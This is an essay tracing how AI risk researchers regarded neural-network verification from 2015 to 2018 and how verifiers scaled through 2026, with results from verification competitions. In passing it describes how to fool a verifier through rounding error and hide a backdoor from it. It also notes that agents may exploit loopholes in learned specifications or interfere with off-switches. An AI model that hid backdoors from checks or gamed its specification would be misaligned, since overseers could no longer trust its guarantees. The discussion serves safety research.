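The result assumes that a smooth function of many independent numbers can describe the images. Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that the result also applies to human vision. If people really are immune to small changes, the assumption fails for natural images, and the ceiling does not apply to those images. They considered robust classification of large, high-dimensional images an entirely open problem, and noted that the provable methods had so far been applied to small datasets such as MNIST.

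## 2015 to 2018: what AI risk researchers said about verification

At the start of 2018, certified training gave useful guarantees for handwritten digits and much weaker ones for harder images. If AI risk researchers made little use of this work, they may not have noticed it, or they may have doubted that it would ever work on large networks. They may also have thought that proofs would not help, because nobody could write a precise specification of safe behaviour for a powerful AI system.

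Doubts about scale are predictions that later results can confirm or refute, but doubts about specifications would remain even if someone built a verifier that was fast on every network.

Some of these researchers noticed this work, since two prominent discussions of AI alignment had cited Reluplex by the end of 2018. They also raised both doubts, but mostly as problems to work on.

### On the agenda before the tools existed

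The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, made verification a research priority before anyone had built a verifier for deep networks. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out FLI's priorities. It first appeared in January 2015 and was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Stuart Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey studied superintelligence at Oxford, and Max Tegmark was FLI's president.

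The Future of Life Institute's research agenda separated verification from validity, which means ensuring that a system with the required formal properties does not behave badly anyway. Under verification, it cited Pulina and Tacchella's work on the robot-arm network and two books on neural networks in critical systems. At the time, the largest verified networks had a few dozen nodes at most.

Russell and colleagues expected AI to be hard to verify. Ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour its designers know, while a robot acts in surroundings they know only in part. Systems that learn are even harder to verify. Statistical learning theory can bound their error, but mostly under unrealistic assumptions, and even then a meaningful guarantee requires "prohibitively large sample sizes". Russell and colleagues did not list the number of nodes in a network as a difficulty. They suggested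 proving only that a system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids having to model the real world. They also suggested building agents from separate modules, so that guarantees about the modules could be combined into a guarantee about the whole agent.

They stated the specification objection in the same text, two years before Reluplex. A verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Such a theorem can be true without the agent being beneficial, either because φ is false in the real world or because behaviour that satisfies ψ is undesirable. Their example of a bad ψ is requiring a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

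The aircraft networks later provided examples of both problems. Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft assumes that the intruder flies straight, so it does not apply to an intruder that turns. And the networks could steer an aircraft into a collision even though they satisfied the property about an intruder straight ahead.

In aviation, engineers can correct a specification once they see such a failure, but Russell and colleagues thought the problem went deeper in AI. They wrote that "it is not possible to verify the specification", because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to compare it with. They doubted that anyone could write down human preferences at all when an agent acts across many domains. They thought even a literal translation of the law into a formal goal was far out of reach, and that it would be unsatisfactory because laws assume that people will apply them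 flexibly.

They still recommended verification for both the short and the long term. They hoped a suitable theory might make it possible to prove that a system cannot take certain kinds of action. This would require specifying the forbidden actions, but not completely describing good behaviour.

A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, repeats these passages and adds that formal verification might be best in the long run but "prohibitively expensive" for the leading teams when they build superintelligence. In that case, ordinary software engineering standards might do more good, and the survey lists the kinds of bug they should target. One is the gradual accumulation of numerical error, which was later a weakness of Reluplex too.

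The doubt about how long verification takes resembles the doubt about scale, but it concerns timing and competition. It could be correct even if large networks could be verified, because a team in a hurry might skip verification if it was too slow.

### A different problem about proof

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, also worked on proof, but it studied how an AI system could trust a successor it had designed. Russell and colleagues treated this as a verification problem specific to the long term and cited MIRI's work on it.

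In a map of research topics, the Future of Life Institute lists the "Löbian obstacle" as well as formal software verification. The obstacle concerns an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. If the agent is to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule, it cannot predict which proofs the successor will find. It therefore needs a general principle that whenever T proves an action is safe, the action is safe. But by Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a consistent system T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot justify trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could trust one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than the one before.

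The obstacle gives no reason to doubt Reluplex, because a trained ReLU network is a fixed function with finitely many cases and the solver does not have to reason about its own reliability. Reluplex also did not bring the successor problem any closer to a solution. A researcher could follow MIRI's work on proof closely without learning anything about ReLU verifiers, and vice versa.

The Future of Life Institute's grants could also support "formal" work that had little to do with checking trained networks. One abstract in its *2015 grant program* proposes to look for formal foundations of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The applicants compared this with the rocket equation of 1903, which describes rockets under ideal conditions and later helped engineers study real ones. Their plans included toy models of an agent that does not resist its programmers'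 attempts to correct its goals. This kind of research might help produce specifications, which verifiers need as input.

### "Often not feasible": the view in June 2016

The clearest early statement about scale is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by machine learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, and wanted to discuss safety in terms of current systems rather than hypothetical superintelligence.

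"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentions formal verification only in a short survey of neighbouring fields. It praises an "impressive and successful effort to formally verify the entire federal aircraft collision avoidance system", then says that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible". The paper gives no reason or source for this last claim, and its references include neither Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper nor the pole-balancing study from Freiburg.

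Amodei and colleagues' praise was too generous, because one of the two papers they cite for it, by Jeannin and colleagues, reports conflicts between the system's table and the paper's safety proof. But their judgement about machine learning was correct in June 2016. Bastani and colleagues had released their linear-program method in May, and it gave estimates rather than guarantees. DLV appeared in October 2016 and Reluplex in February 2017, so Amodei and colleagues cannot have considered and dismissed these tools.

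"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists five problems, and its choice of them may reveal more about how the researchers saw verification than their remark about feasibility. The paper puts attacks on machine learning systems under security, which it treats as a related problem outside the list. Adversarial examples had revived interest in verification, so under this classification the new verifiers belonged mainly to security. Three of the five listed problems arise because the designer's objective is wrong or impractical to check often, and a faster verifier would not solve any of those three.

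Their discussion of side effects shows how hard it can be to write even a modest specification. A robot told to move a box across a room may knock over a vase, because nobody mentioned the vase. Listing every object it might damage is hopeless, so they considered a general rule against changing the environment:

- Penalise the distance between the current state of the room and its initial state. The robot then has a reason to resist every change, including those that other people make.
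- Compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This excludes changes the robot did not cause, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.
- Limit the robot's influence, measured by how much information its actions could convey to its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes then counts as a single bit, because it has only two positions. A bystander who writes down everything the robot does gives it the maximum influence.

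Each rule is precise enough to be a candidate for ψ, but a system could obey any one of them and still do what its designers wanted that rule to prevent. Amodei and colleagues did not use this as an argument against verification. They wrote favourably about machine learning "with contracts", in which a system would meet a well-defined promise about its behaviour, as good software components do. One technique they mention alters a trained model so that chosen safety properties hold.

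### People and money in common

AI risk researchers and verification researchers were in contact throughout this period. In the 2017 version of the DLV paper, Huang and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as evidence that AI safety was receiving more attention. Next to it they cite *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh released in the same month in 2016. The DLV paper and *Concrete Problems* both thank Ian Goodfellow, whose work on adversarial examples had helped start the field.

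The closest link between AI risk research and verification is Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and, a year and a half later, helped develop the semidefinite certificate for networks with one hidden layer. Percy Liang, who worked on the certificate with him, had given a talk in 2015 called "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", which *Concrete Problems* cites in its passage on contracts. Liang evidently did not regard the specification problem as a reason to avoid work on certified defences.

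Huang and colleagues also acknowledged that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense", because the ideal is to match human perception. They used local robustness to work without one. Researchers who built verifiers and those who worried about catastrophe therefore agreed that a specification was missing, but they drew different conclusions about what to work on next.

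Funding for research on AI risk was growing quickly from a low base. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million to pass on to researchers, while MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. The FLI survey addressed potential grant applicants, so anyone who wanted to verify learning systems could read it as an invitation. An FLI grant supported Paul Christiano, another author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The British research council EPSRC, a more conventional sponsor, funded DLV through a programme on mobile autonomy.

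These contacts suggest that at least some people in the AI risk community probably knew about verification. They do not show that most of its members had read the papers, or that funders had compared verification with other kinds of research and decided against it.

### February 2018: two obstacles, kept apart

In early February 2018, shortly after the semidefinite certificate appeared, Christiano gave it and Reluplex as examples of verification, one of three approaches to making AI systems reliable in the worst case. The other two were adversarial training and transparency, by which he meant understanding what happens inside a model. He did not work on any of the three and described his view as an outsider's.

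He wanted more than good average performance because a powerful system might do irreversible damage the first time it failed badly. Searching for failures and training against them may not be enough to prevent this. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a search that runs a thousand times longer finds only about ten more failures, and a system used worldwide will encounter situations that its developers' search never reached. A proof could cover these situations without anyone finding them first.

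Christiano saw two obstacles to verification, complexity and specification. He thought complexity was a serious challenge but did not clearly doom the approach if developers were free to train the model to be easy to verify, and if the property was an easy one that the model satisfied by a comfortable margin.

Results from 2017 support both conditions. Wong and Kolter's bound was useful only for image classifiers trained with it, and both Ehlers and Bunel's group found borderline properties the hardest to prove. But these results came from small networks, and they don't show that avoiding a catastrophe would be one of the easier properties to prove.

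Specification seemed worse to him, and at first sight looked more like a fatal flaw than a difficulty. He offered three ways around it, but didn't think any of them was sufficient by itself.

One idea was to use a slow, reliable model of a human overseer as the specification. The overseer model would judge whether an output was catastrophically bad. It could be much slower than the system because it would not have to run when the system was in use. Verification would transfer the slow model's reliability to the faster system. The difficulty would then lie in making the overseer model trustworthy.

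Another was to build up the overseer in stages, using a procedure he called amplification, in which an overseer uses many copies of a weaker system to answer questions too hard for one copy. If developers could trust the first stage, they might be able to use verification to extend that trust to each later one. Worst-case guarantees might be easier to obtain at the first stage, because the systems would be weak and the questions limited.

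The last was to do without an explicit specification by changing what counts as an attack. A relaxation in effect gives the attacker more options than real inputs do, so if no attack succeeds with these, none succeeds in reality. Christiano suggested extending a checker for catastrophes so that it could also judge attacks that no real input could produce. It is not obvious how this would work, because a checker trained on real behaviour has no natural output for a combination of values that cannot occur.

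The sharpest criticism came after the February discussion, in an exchange that followed the second appearance of Christiano's argument. One critic thought the specification problem nearly ruled out verification unless researchers combined verification with other methods. The critic argued that even with a model of the overseer as the specification, most verification methods would need unlimited, fast access to it, whereas human judgement is slow and expensive. The reply was that if the specification needed somewhat more resources than the model being verified, verification should need only somewhat more resources too.

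The strength of this reply depends on the form of the specification. If it is another ReLU network, a solver like Reluplex can join the two networks and search for an input on which the combined network's output indicates a violation, instead of checking one input after another. A controller with 300 ReLUs and a specification network with 300 become a single problem with 600. The extra ReLUs could still slow the solver, as they did when Katz and colleagues needed two copies of a network to check global robustness. If the specification exists only as a person's opinions, the critic is right, because nobody can encode a person in an SMT solver. Someone first has to train a model of those opinions, and the proof then depends on that model.

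The critic still supported further work on verification because it could rule out some additional kinds of failure.

### November 2018: optimism about scale

By the end of 2018, some AI risk researchers were also optimistic about scale. In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The paper describes how to train agents when nobody can write down the goal. A reward model learns from people's feedback which outcomes they prefer, and the agent then learns by trial and error to get a high score from that model.

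"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) lists formal verification as one of five ways to establish trust in agents trained with reward modeling, along with design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees. Citing the Reluplex paper, it says that recent progress "opens the door for formal verification of trained models". Other groups had verified networks with over a million parameters, which suggested, according to the paper, that verifying agents of practical size "might soon be within reach".

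The evidence did not fully support this forecast. Those results were mostly about image classifiers and small changes to individual images, and Tjeng and colleagues had found that a network's size poorly predicts how hard a proof is. Leike and colleagues wanted to verify properties such as not interfering with an off-switch and not causing side effects. These properties concern what an agent does over many steps in an environment. The closed-loop problem for aircraft also involves many steps, and proofs about single decisions had not solved it even for networks with five inputs.

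They answered the specification objection by proposing to learn the specification as well. If a model can learn what people want accurately enough, nobody has to write the requirement by hand. They conceded that a correctness proof would then be "only as useful as this learned specification is accurate".

They also checked how accurate learned goals were by comparing the reward a model had learned from human preferences with the true score in nine Atari games. The two matched well in some games, including Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye. A proof that an agent meets the learned goal for Private Eye would therefore be weak evidence that it plays the game well.

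An error that makes a learned specification too lenient is much more dangerous than one that makes it too strict. If the specification is too strict, the verifier returns a counterexample, and a person who looks at it can see that the behaviour was harmless, but if it is too lenient, the verifier returns a proof and nothing draws attention to the mistake. Leike and colleagues point out that networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLUs extrapolate linearly far beyond their training data, so a learned reward can grow without limit for extreme inputs. A verifier has to cover every input in its set, including those for which the learned specification is least reliable.

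Training networks to be verifiable, which had made certified defences possible, could make this worse. Leike and colleagues warned that an agent trained to satisfy a learned specification may exploit its loopholes, just as an agent can exploit a flawed reward. They proposed to keep updating the specification with human feedback during training, because this had helped with flawed rewards. It was an open question whether such feedback could make a learned specification reliable for every input in a large set.

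### How good the reasons were in early 2018

The doubt about scale was well founded in early 2018. Wong and Kolter themselves had ruled out applying their method to ImageNet. But "not feasible" was no longer accurate as a general description, since verifiers could already prove useful properties of small networks. Whether training for verifiability would extend this to larger networks was a matter of judgement, and Christiano's view that it was challenging but not hopeless was reasonable.

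The specification objection is strong against the hope of proving an advanced AI system safe in general, but weaker against proofs of particular properties. Russell and colleagues gave the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, for which engineers had proved a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. That proof is useful even though it does not establish that people will use the computer well. Similarly, a proof that a controller never gives a certain command in a certain range of states could be valuable without a definition of "beneficial". It would not rule out harm that arose in a way the specification's writers had not anticipated, which is the kind of harm that worried many AI risk researchers most.

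Both doubts concern what a proof would require of the output or how long it would take to find. The certified defences were also limited in the inputs they covered, because each certificate applied only to inputs near one known image. Christiano was worried about situations unlike anything in training, which Amodei and colleagues had made one of their five problems. In such a situation there may be no nearby input with a known correct answer, so a local robustness proof would have no correct answer to preserve. Reluplex could check whole regions of inputs, including states that had never occurred in training, but only against a written rule for the region.

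## 2018 to 2026: how far the methods scaled

Results since 2018 make it possible to check the doubt about scale. In January 2018, some of the Reluplex team and researchers from Intel wrote in a short progress report, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), that verifiers would need to handle thousands of nodes or more before they could be adopted in practice. They proposed building solvers specialised for neural networks and designing networks that are easier to verify. A designer could prune a network, store its weights at low precision, or replace one large network with several small ones, as the ACAS Xu group had done for other reasons. Kuper, Katz and colleagues had also noticed that networks with many narrow layers were usually easier for their solver than networks with a few wide ones, so size wasn't the only factor.

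Verifiers passed the target long ago. Both proposals contributed, though not quite in the form the team had in mind. The strongest verifiers now rely mainly on bounds computed on graphics processors instead of the simplex method, and networks have become easier to verify mostly because of how people train them.

### From simplex to bound propagation

In 2019, Katz and colleagues replaced Reluplex with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that accepts more kinds of network and can split a problem across many processors. The larger gains came from computing bounds faster. The best method of Bunel and colleagues searched few regions but spent a long time on each, mostly solving linear programs. A backward pass like Wong and Kolter's gives similar bounds without a linear programming solver, and a graphics processor can run it for many regions at once.

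The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this pass with branch and bound. The α and β in its name are two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds. The α values are the slopes of lines that bound ReLUs from below. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid. Wong and Kolter fixed the slope by a formula, while α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. In the example network with x between −0.2 and 0.4, the formula gives slopes of 2/3 and 1/3 for the two hidden nodes, so the lower bound on y is x/3, which can be as low as −0.067. If both slopes are equal, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum.

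The β values let the bounds take account of case splits. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the search has fixed the first node as active, which means x ≥ 0. The triangle for the second node gives q ≤ (1 − x)/2, and a pass that only knows the original input range concludes that q could be 1. Since x can't be negative here, adding βx to the right-hand side keeps the inequality valid for any β ≥ 0. With β = ½ the x terms cancel, and the bound drops to 0.5. (Recalculating the second node's range would show that q is 0.)

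The tool won the field's annual competition in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and again in 2026. It still uses much of the work of 2017, including the branch-and-bound scheme that Bunel and colleagues described, and for smaller networks it can switch to the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, has a design closer to Planet's, with a SAT-style search that learns from conflicts and a separate component that computes bounds.

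Researchers still extend Reluplex itself, but *Conv-Reluplex* is weak evidence that the original method remains competitive. It applies the 2017 solver only to the last, fully connected part of a network for MNIST digits. It therefore checks changes to the features that earlier layers extract, and a proof doesn't directly give a safe range for the pixels. When the solver finds a counterexample, the program works backwards through the pooling and convolution layers to construct an image. As described, the pooling step can lower feature values but can't raise them, so someone has to run the finished image through the network before counting it as a counterexample. The network has just over 4,000 ReLUs, and the paper states that networks for ImageNet are too large. It doesn't compare the framework with any other current tool.

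### The aircraft networks again

The ACAS Xu properties allow a fairly direct comparison between 2017 and now. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 cases, covering the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools solved every case within a limit of 116 seconds, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out.

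Reluplex took more than two and a half hours per network on average to check Property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score for a distant intruder, and it failed to finish on four networks. The first 45 entries in the 2026 results appear to be this property. PyRAT, a French verifier that came third overall, proved each in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, or about 73 seconds in total. These times apparently exclude start-up, which adds 7.5 seconds per run. Without start-up, the average proof is about 6,000 times faster than in 2017.

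Better hardware explains part of this, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor. But nnenum, a tool that ran on 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, also proved all 45 cases, taking 1 to 78 seconds each. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better algorithms. The ten properties are the same as before, and proving them faster does not address the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

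### Larger networks, and why parameters are a poor measure

The main track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
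| Image generator joined to a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
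| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

In 2016, DLV reported a "safe" result on VGG16 after a partial search. Verifiers can now prove some properties of this network, at least up to rounding errors. The 18 properties cover changes to anything from a single pixel to every value in the image, but Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes are.

The proportions in the table do not measure how hard each type of network is in general, because the designers of the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed cases that a simple bound could already prove. Even so, the number of parameters is a bad guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all the VGG16 properties but left 77 of 200 cases unsolved on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. On the quadrotor benchmark, whose network has 275 parameters, only one other tool solved all 80 cases, and the rest solved at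 most nine each.

VGG16 shows how loosely parameter and ReLU counts are related. About 90% of its parameters belong to the last three layers, which contain only 8,192 ReLUs. The convolutional layers before them have about 13.5 million ReLUs but few parameters, because each layer applies the same small set of weights across the image. The specification determines how many of those ReLUs a verifier has to consider. In the first layer, each node takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. If only one pixel can change, at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million nodes are affected, and the rest have known values.

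Verifiers can therefore often handle a large network when the set of inputs is small. In one benchmark, for indoor robots, the verifier must check whether a classifier with up to 7.4 million parameters still recognises an object when the camera moves by a tiny amount, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 cases.

Li and Nguyen's tool Relusplitter shows the effect of undecided ReLUs without changing the specification or what the network computes. It rewrites a network so that ReLUs whose state was known become undecided, while the output stays the same for every input. One could do this as follows. Suppose a node receives a value z between 1 and 3, so that it is always active and outputs z. Replace it with two nodes and compute

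2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

This also equals z, but both new nodes receive values between −1 and 1, so they are undecided. At z = 2, their triangle relaxations allow each to output anything from 0 to 0.5, so the relaxed result can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, whereas the original node gave exactly 2. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 cases in a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT solved 94.

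### A limit on relaxations

A better linear programming solver would not help in this example, because the triangle is the smallest convex region for a single ReLU. Every method that relaxes one node at a time has the same limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this limit matters for trained networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used more than 22 processor-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between the robustness that fast methods could prove and the upper bound on robustness found by attacks.

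This makes it hard to certify an ordinary network with a single quick calculation. One solution is to split cases, but that brings back the exponential worst case. Another is to add constraints that involve several nodes at once. In the example above, the constraint ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) = z − 2 makes the result exact again. α,β-CROWN also adds constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten its bounds during the search.

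SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition, gives an idea of how much the search contributes. It runs one attack and then tries to prove the property with optimised bounds, without splitting any cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, about 27% as many. The share of proofs would be higher on a random selection of properties, because the benchmarks were filtered. Still, most proofs on these benchmarks needed more than a single relaxation, while an attack is usually enough to show that a property is false.

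### Interval training

Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, returned to interval bounds for certified training. These bounds are far too loose to certify an ordinary network, but they take much less computation than Wong and Kolter's, so developers can train larger networks with them. Training with the bounds also makes them tighter.

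Training on interval bounds alone tends to make a network much less accurate. A later method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of a loss from an attack, which underestimates the worst case, and a loss from interval bounds, which overestimates it. With a small weight on the interval loss, the network stays more accurate, but its interval bounds are too loose to certify many images, so a complete verifier is needed for those. The verifier also depends on the training, which leaves it fewer difficult ReLUs.

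For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks in this way and describes them as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. With distance measured as the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm), the best results on CIFAR-10 were:

- At ε = 2/255, the network classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.04% of all images. The network that Tjeng and colleagues checked at this radius had a certified accuracy of 49.80%.
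- At ε = 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images was 57.19% and certified accuracy 35.49%, compared with 27.07% and 22.40% for the earlier network.

For TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best certified accuracy was 28.35% at ε = 1/255.

These are real improvements, especially in ordinary accuracy, but the best network still can't be certified for almost two thirds of the images against changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel, which are hard to notice. It also gets 43% of all the images wrong even without an attack.

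Verification has become a bottleneck again. At ε = 2/255, Kaulen also trained a wider network, which was more accurate than the narrower one on unaltered images (85.37%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.28%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the wider network's images, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The corresponding limit for the narrower network is 72.62%, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

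### Randomised smoothing

For full-size ImageNet photographs, the best-known certificates avoid the ReLUs altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and outputs the most frequent label. If the true probability of that label is at least p, with p above one half, then the new classifier gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

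σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives about 1.16.

This is because moving the image a short distance shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one, so the probability of a label can't change by much, whatever the network does. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's structure, and the computation required grows only with the computation needed to run the network.

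The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate and accepted a 0.1% chance that any given certificate was wrong. The method also needs a network that classifies noisy images well, and more noise gives larger radii but lower accuracy.

On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at a Euclidean (L²) radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In 2022, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before passing the image to an existing classifier. No deterministic method had come close on full-size ImageNet images.

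A radius of 0.5 allows only a small change to the picture as a whole. An attacker could use all of it to change one colour value in one pixel by 127 brightness levels, but spreading it evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture would change each by about a third of a level. The 71% can't be compared directly with the 35.49% for CIFAR-10, because there every value may change by up to eight levels.

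### Rounding errors and other wrong answers

Katz and colleagues warned in 2017 that rounding could make Reluplex declare a false specification proved. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone could cause such errors on purpose. Near 10¹⁷, numbers in the usual 64-bit format are 16 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁷ and then subtracts 10¹⁷ gets 0. Zombori and colleagues used this effect to build networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues calculated. They could also give a network a backdoor, a trigger that changes its behaviour, without the verifier detecting it.

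Their attack requires control over the network's weights. Jia and Rinard (2020) also found verification errors in networks that nobody had tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they adjusted an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Rounding errors can change the result that close to the boundary, and Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples that the verifier had ruled out.

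Adding very small random changes to the weights defeats the attack by Zombori and colleagues, but the underlying problem is harder to remove because the network also rounds its calculations. Even a correct proof about real numbers may not hold for the program that runs, and two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can classify a borderline input differently.

The competition also had this problem. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

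In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, nnenum gave 58 and NeuralSAT gave 94. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool, gave 955, which its developer partly blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Five tools gave none, including Vibecheck, which came second overall. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

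A clean record is only moderate evidence that a tool is correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this problem. One hides counterexamples where common attacks are unlikely to find them, and it exposed α,β-CROWN's single error. The other translates logical formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, using ideas from the 2017 NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all 100 cases in this second benchmark, but SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

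The more thorough solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. In the example network, adding the triangle constraints gave y ≤ 1, which rules out y > 1.2. The proof lists the constraints and their weights in the sum, which are all 1 here. A checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do in exact arithmetic. A search with case splits needs one such list for every case it rules out.

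Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, five years after the Reluplex paper had left it for future work. On the aircraft networks, it succeeded in almost all cases and took little extra time. The competition does not require such proofs yet, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. PyRAT offers a partial alternative by accounting for rounding in its bounds. However, its developers claim this only for ordinary processors, and in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a graphics processor. Like Reluplex's proofs, most of the competition's proofs are still strong evidence but not a mathematical guarantee.

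### Transformers and language models

Modern language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of ReLU networks. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. A transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and apply an exponential function to some of the products. Fixing the state of every ReLU therefore doesn't make the problem linear. Verifiers also have to relax the products and exponentials, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

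The transformers in the competition classify CIFAR-10 images. Their designers kept them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads each, and replaced a standard normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The property to be verified is local robustness when each pixel value can change by one brightness level. α,β-CROWN proved it in 123 of 200 cases, with a limit of 100 seconds per case.

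Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This benchmark can't show whether that is an advance, because its designers had removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example. A program that always answered "proved" would probably get the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

In the competition's language benchmark, the proofs cover only a small classifier and leave out the existing language model that supplies its input. That model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark's designers reduced to 30. The classifier, which has a single layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters, then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The specification requires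 the classifier to give the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Some counterexamples may correspond to no real sentence, since most points in a box probably don't.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to verify something closer to a real language model. The method checks whether the output stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input text inside the model. The output is a sentence's sentiment label for BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, and the most likely next token out of 50,257 for GPT-2, which has 124 million. With changes limited to a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 text samples on GPT-2.

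It is doubtful whether these certificates are proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment, which a sound bound would not need. Testing is still a sensible way to choose the factor. Some of the certificates were wrong with a factor of 1.5, but with a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks found no errors in 450 tests.

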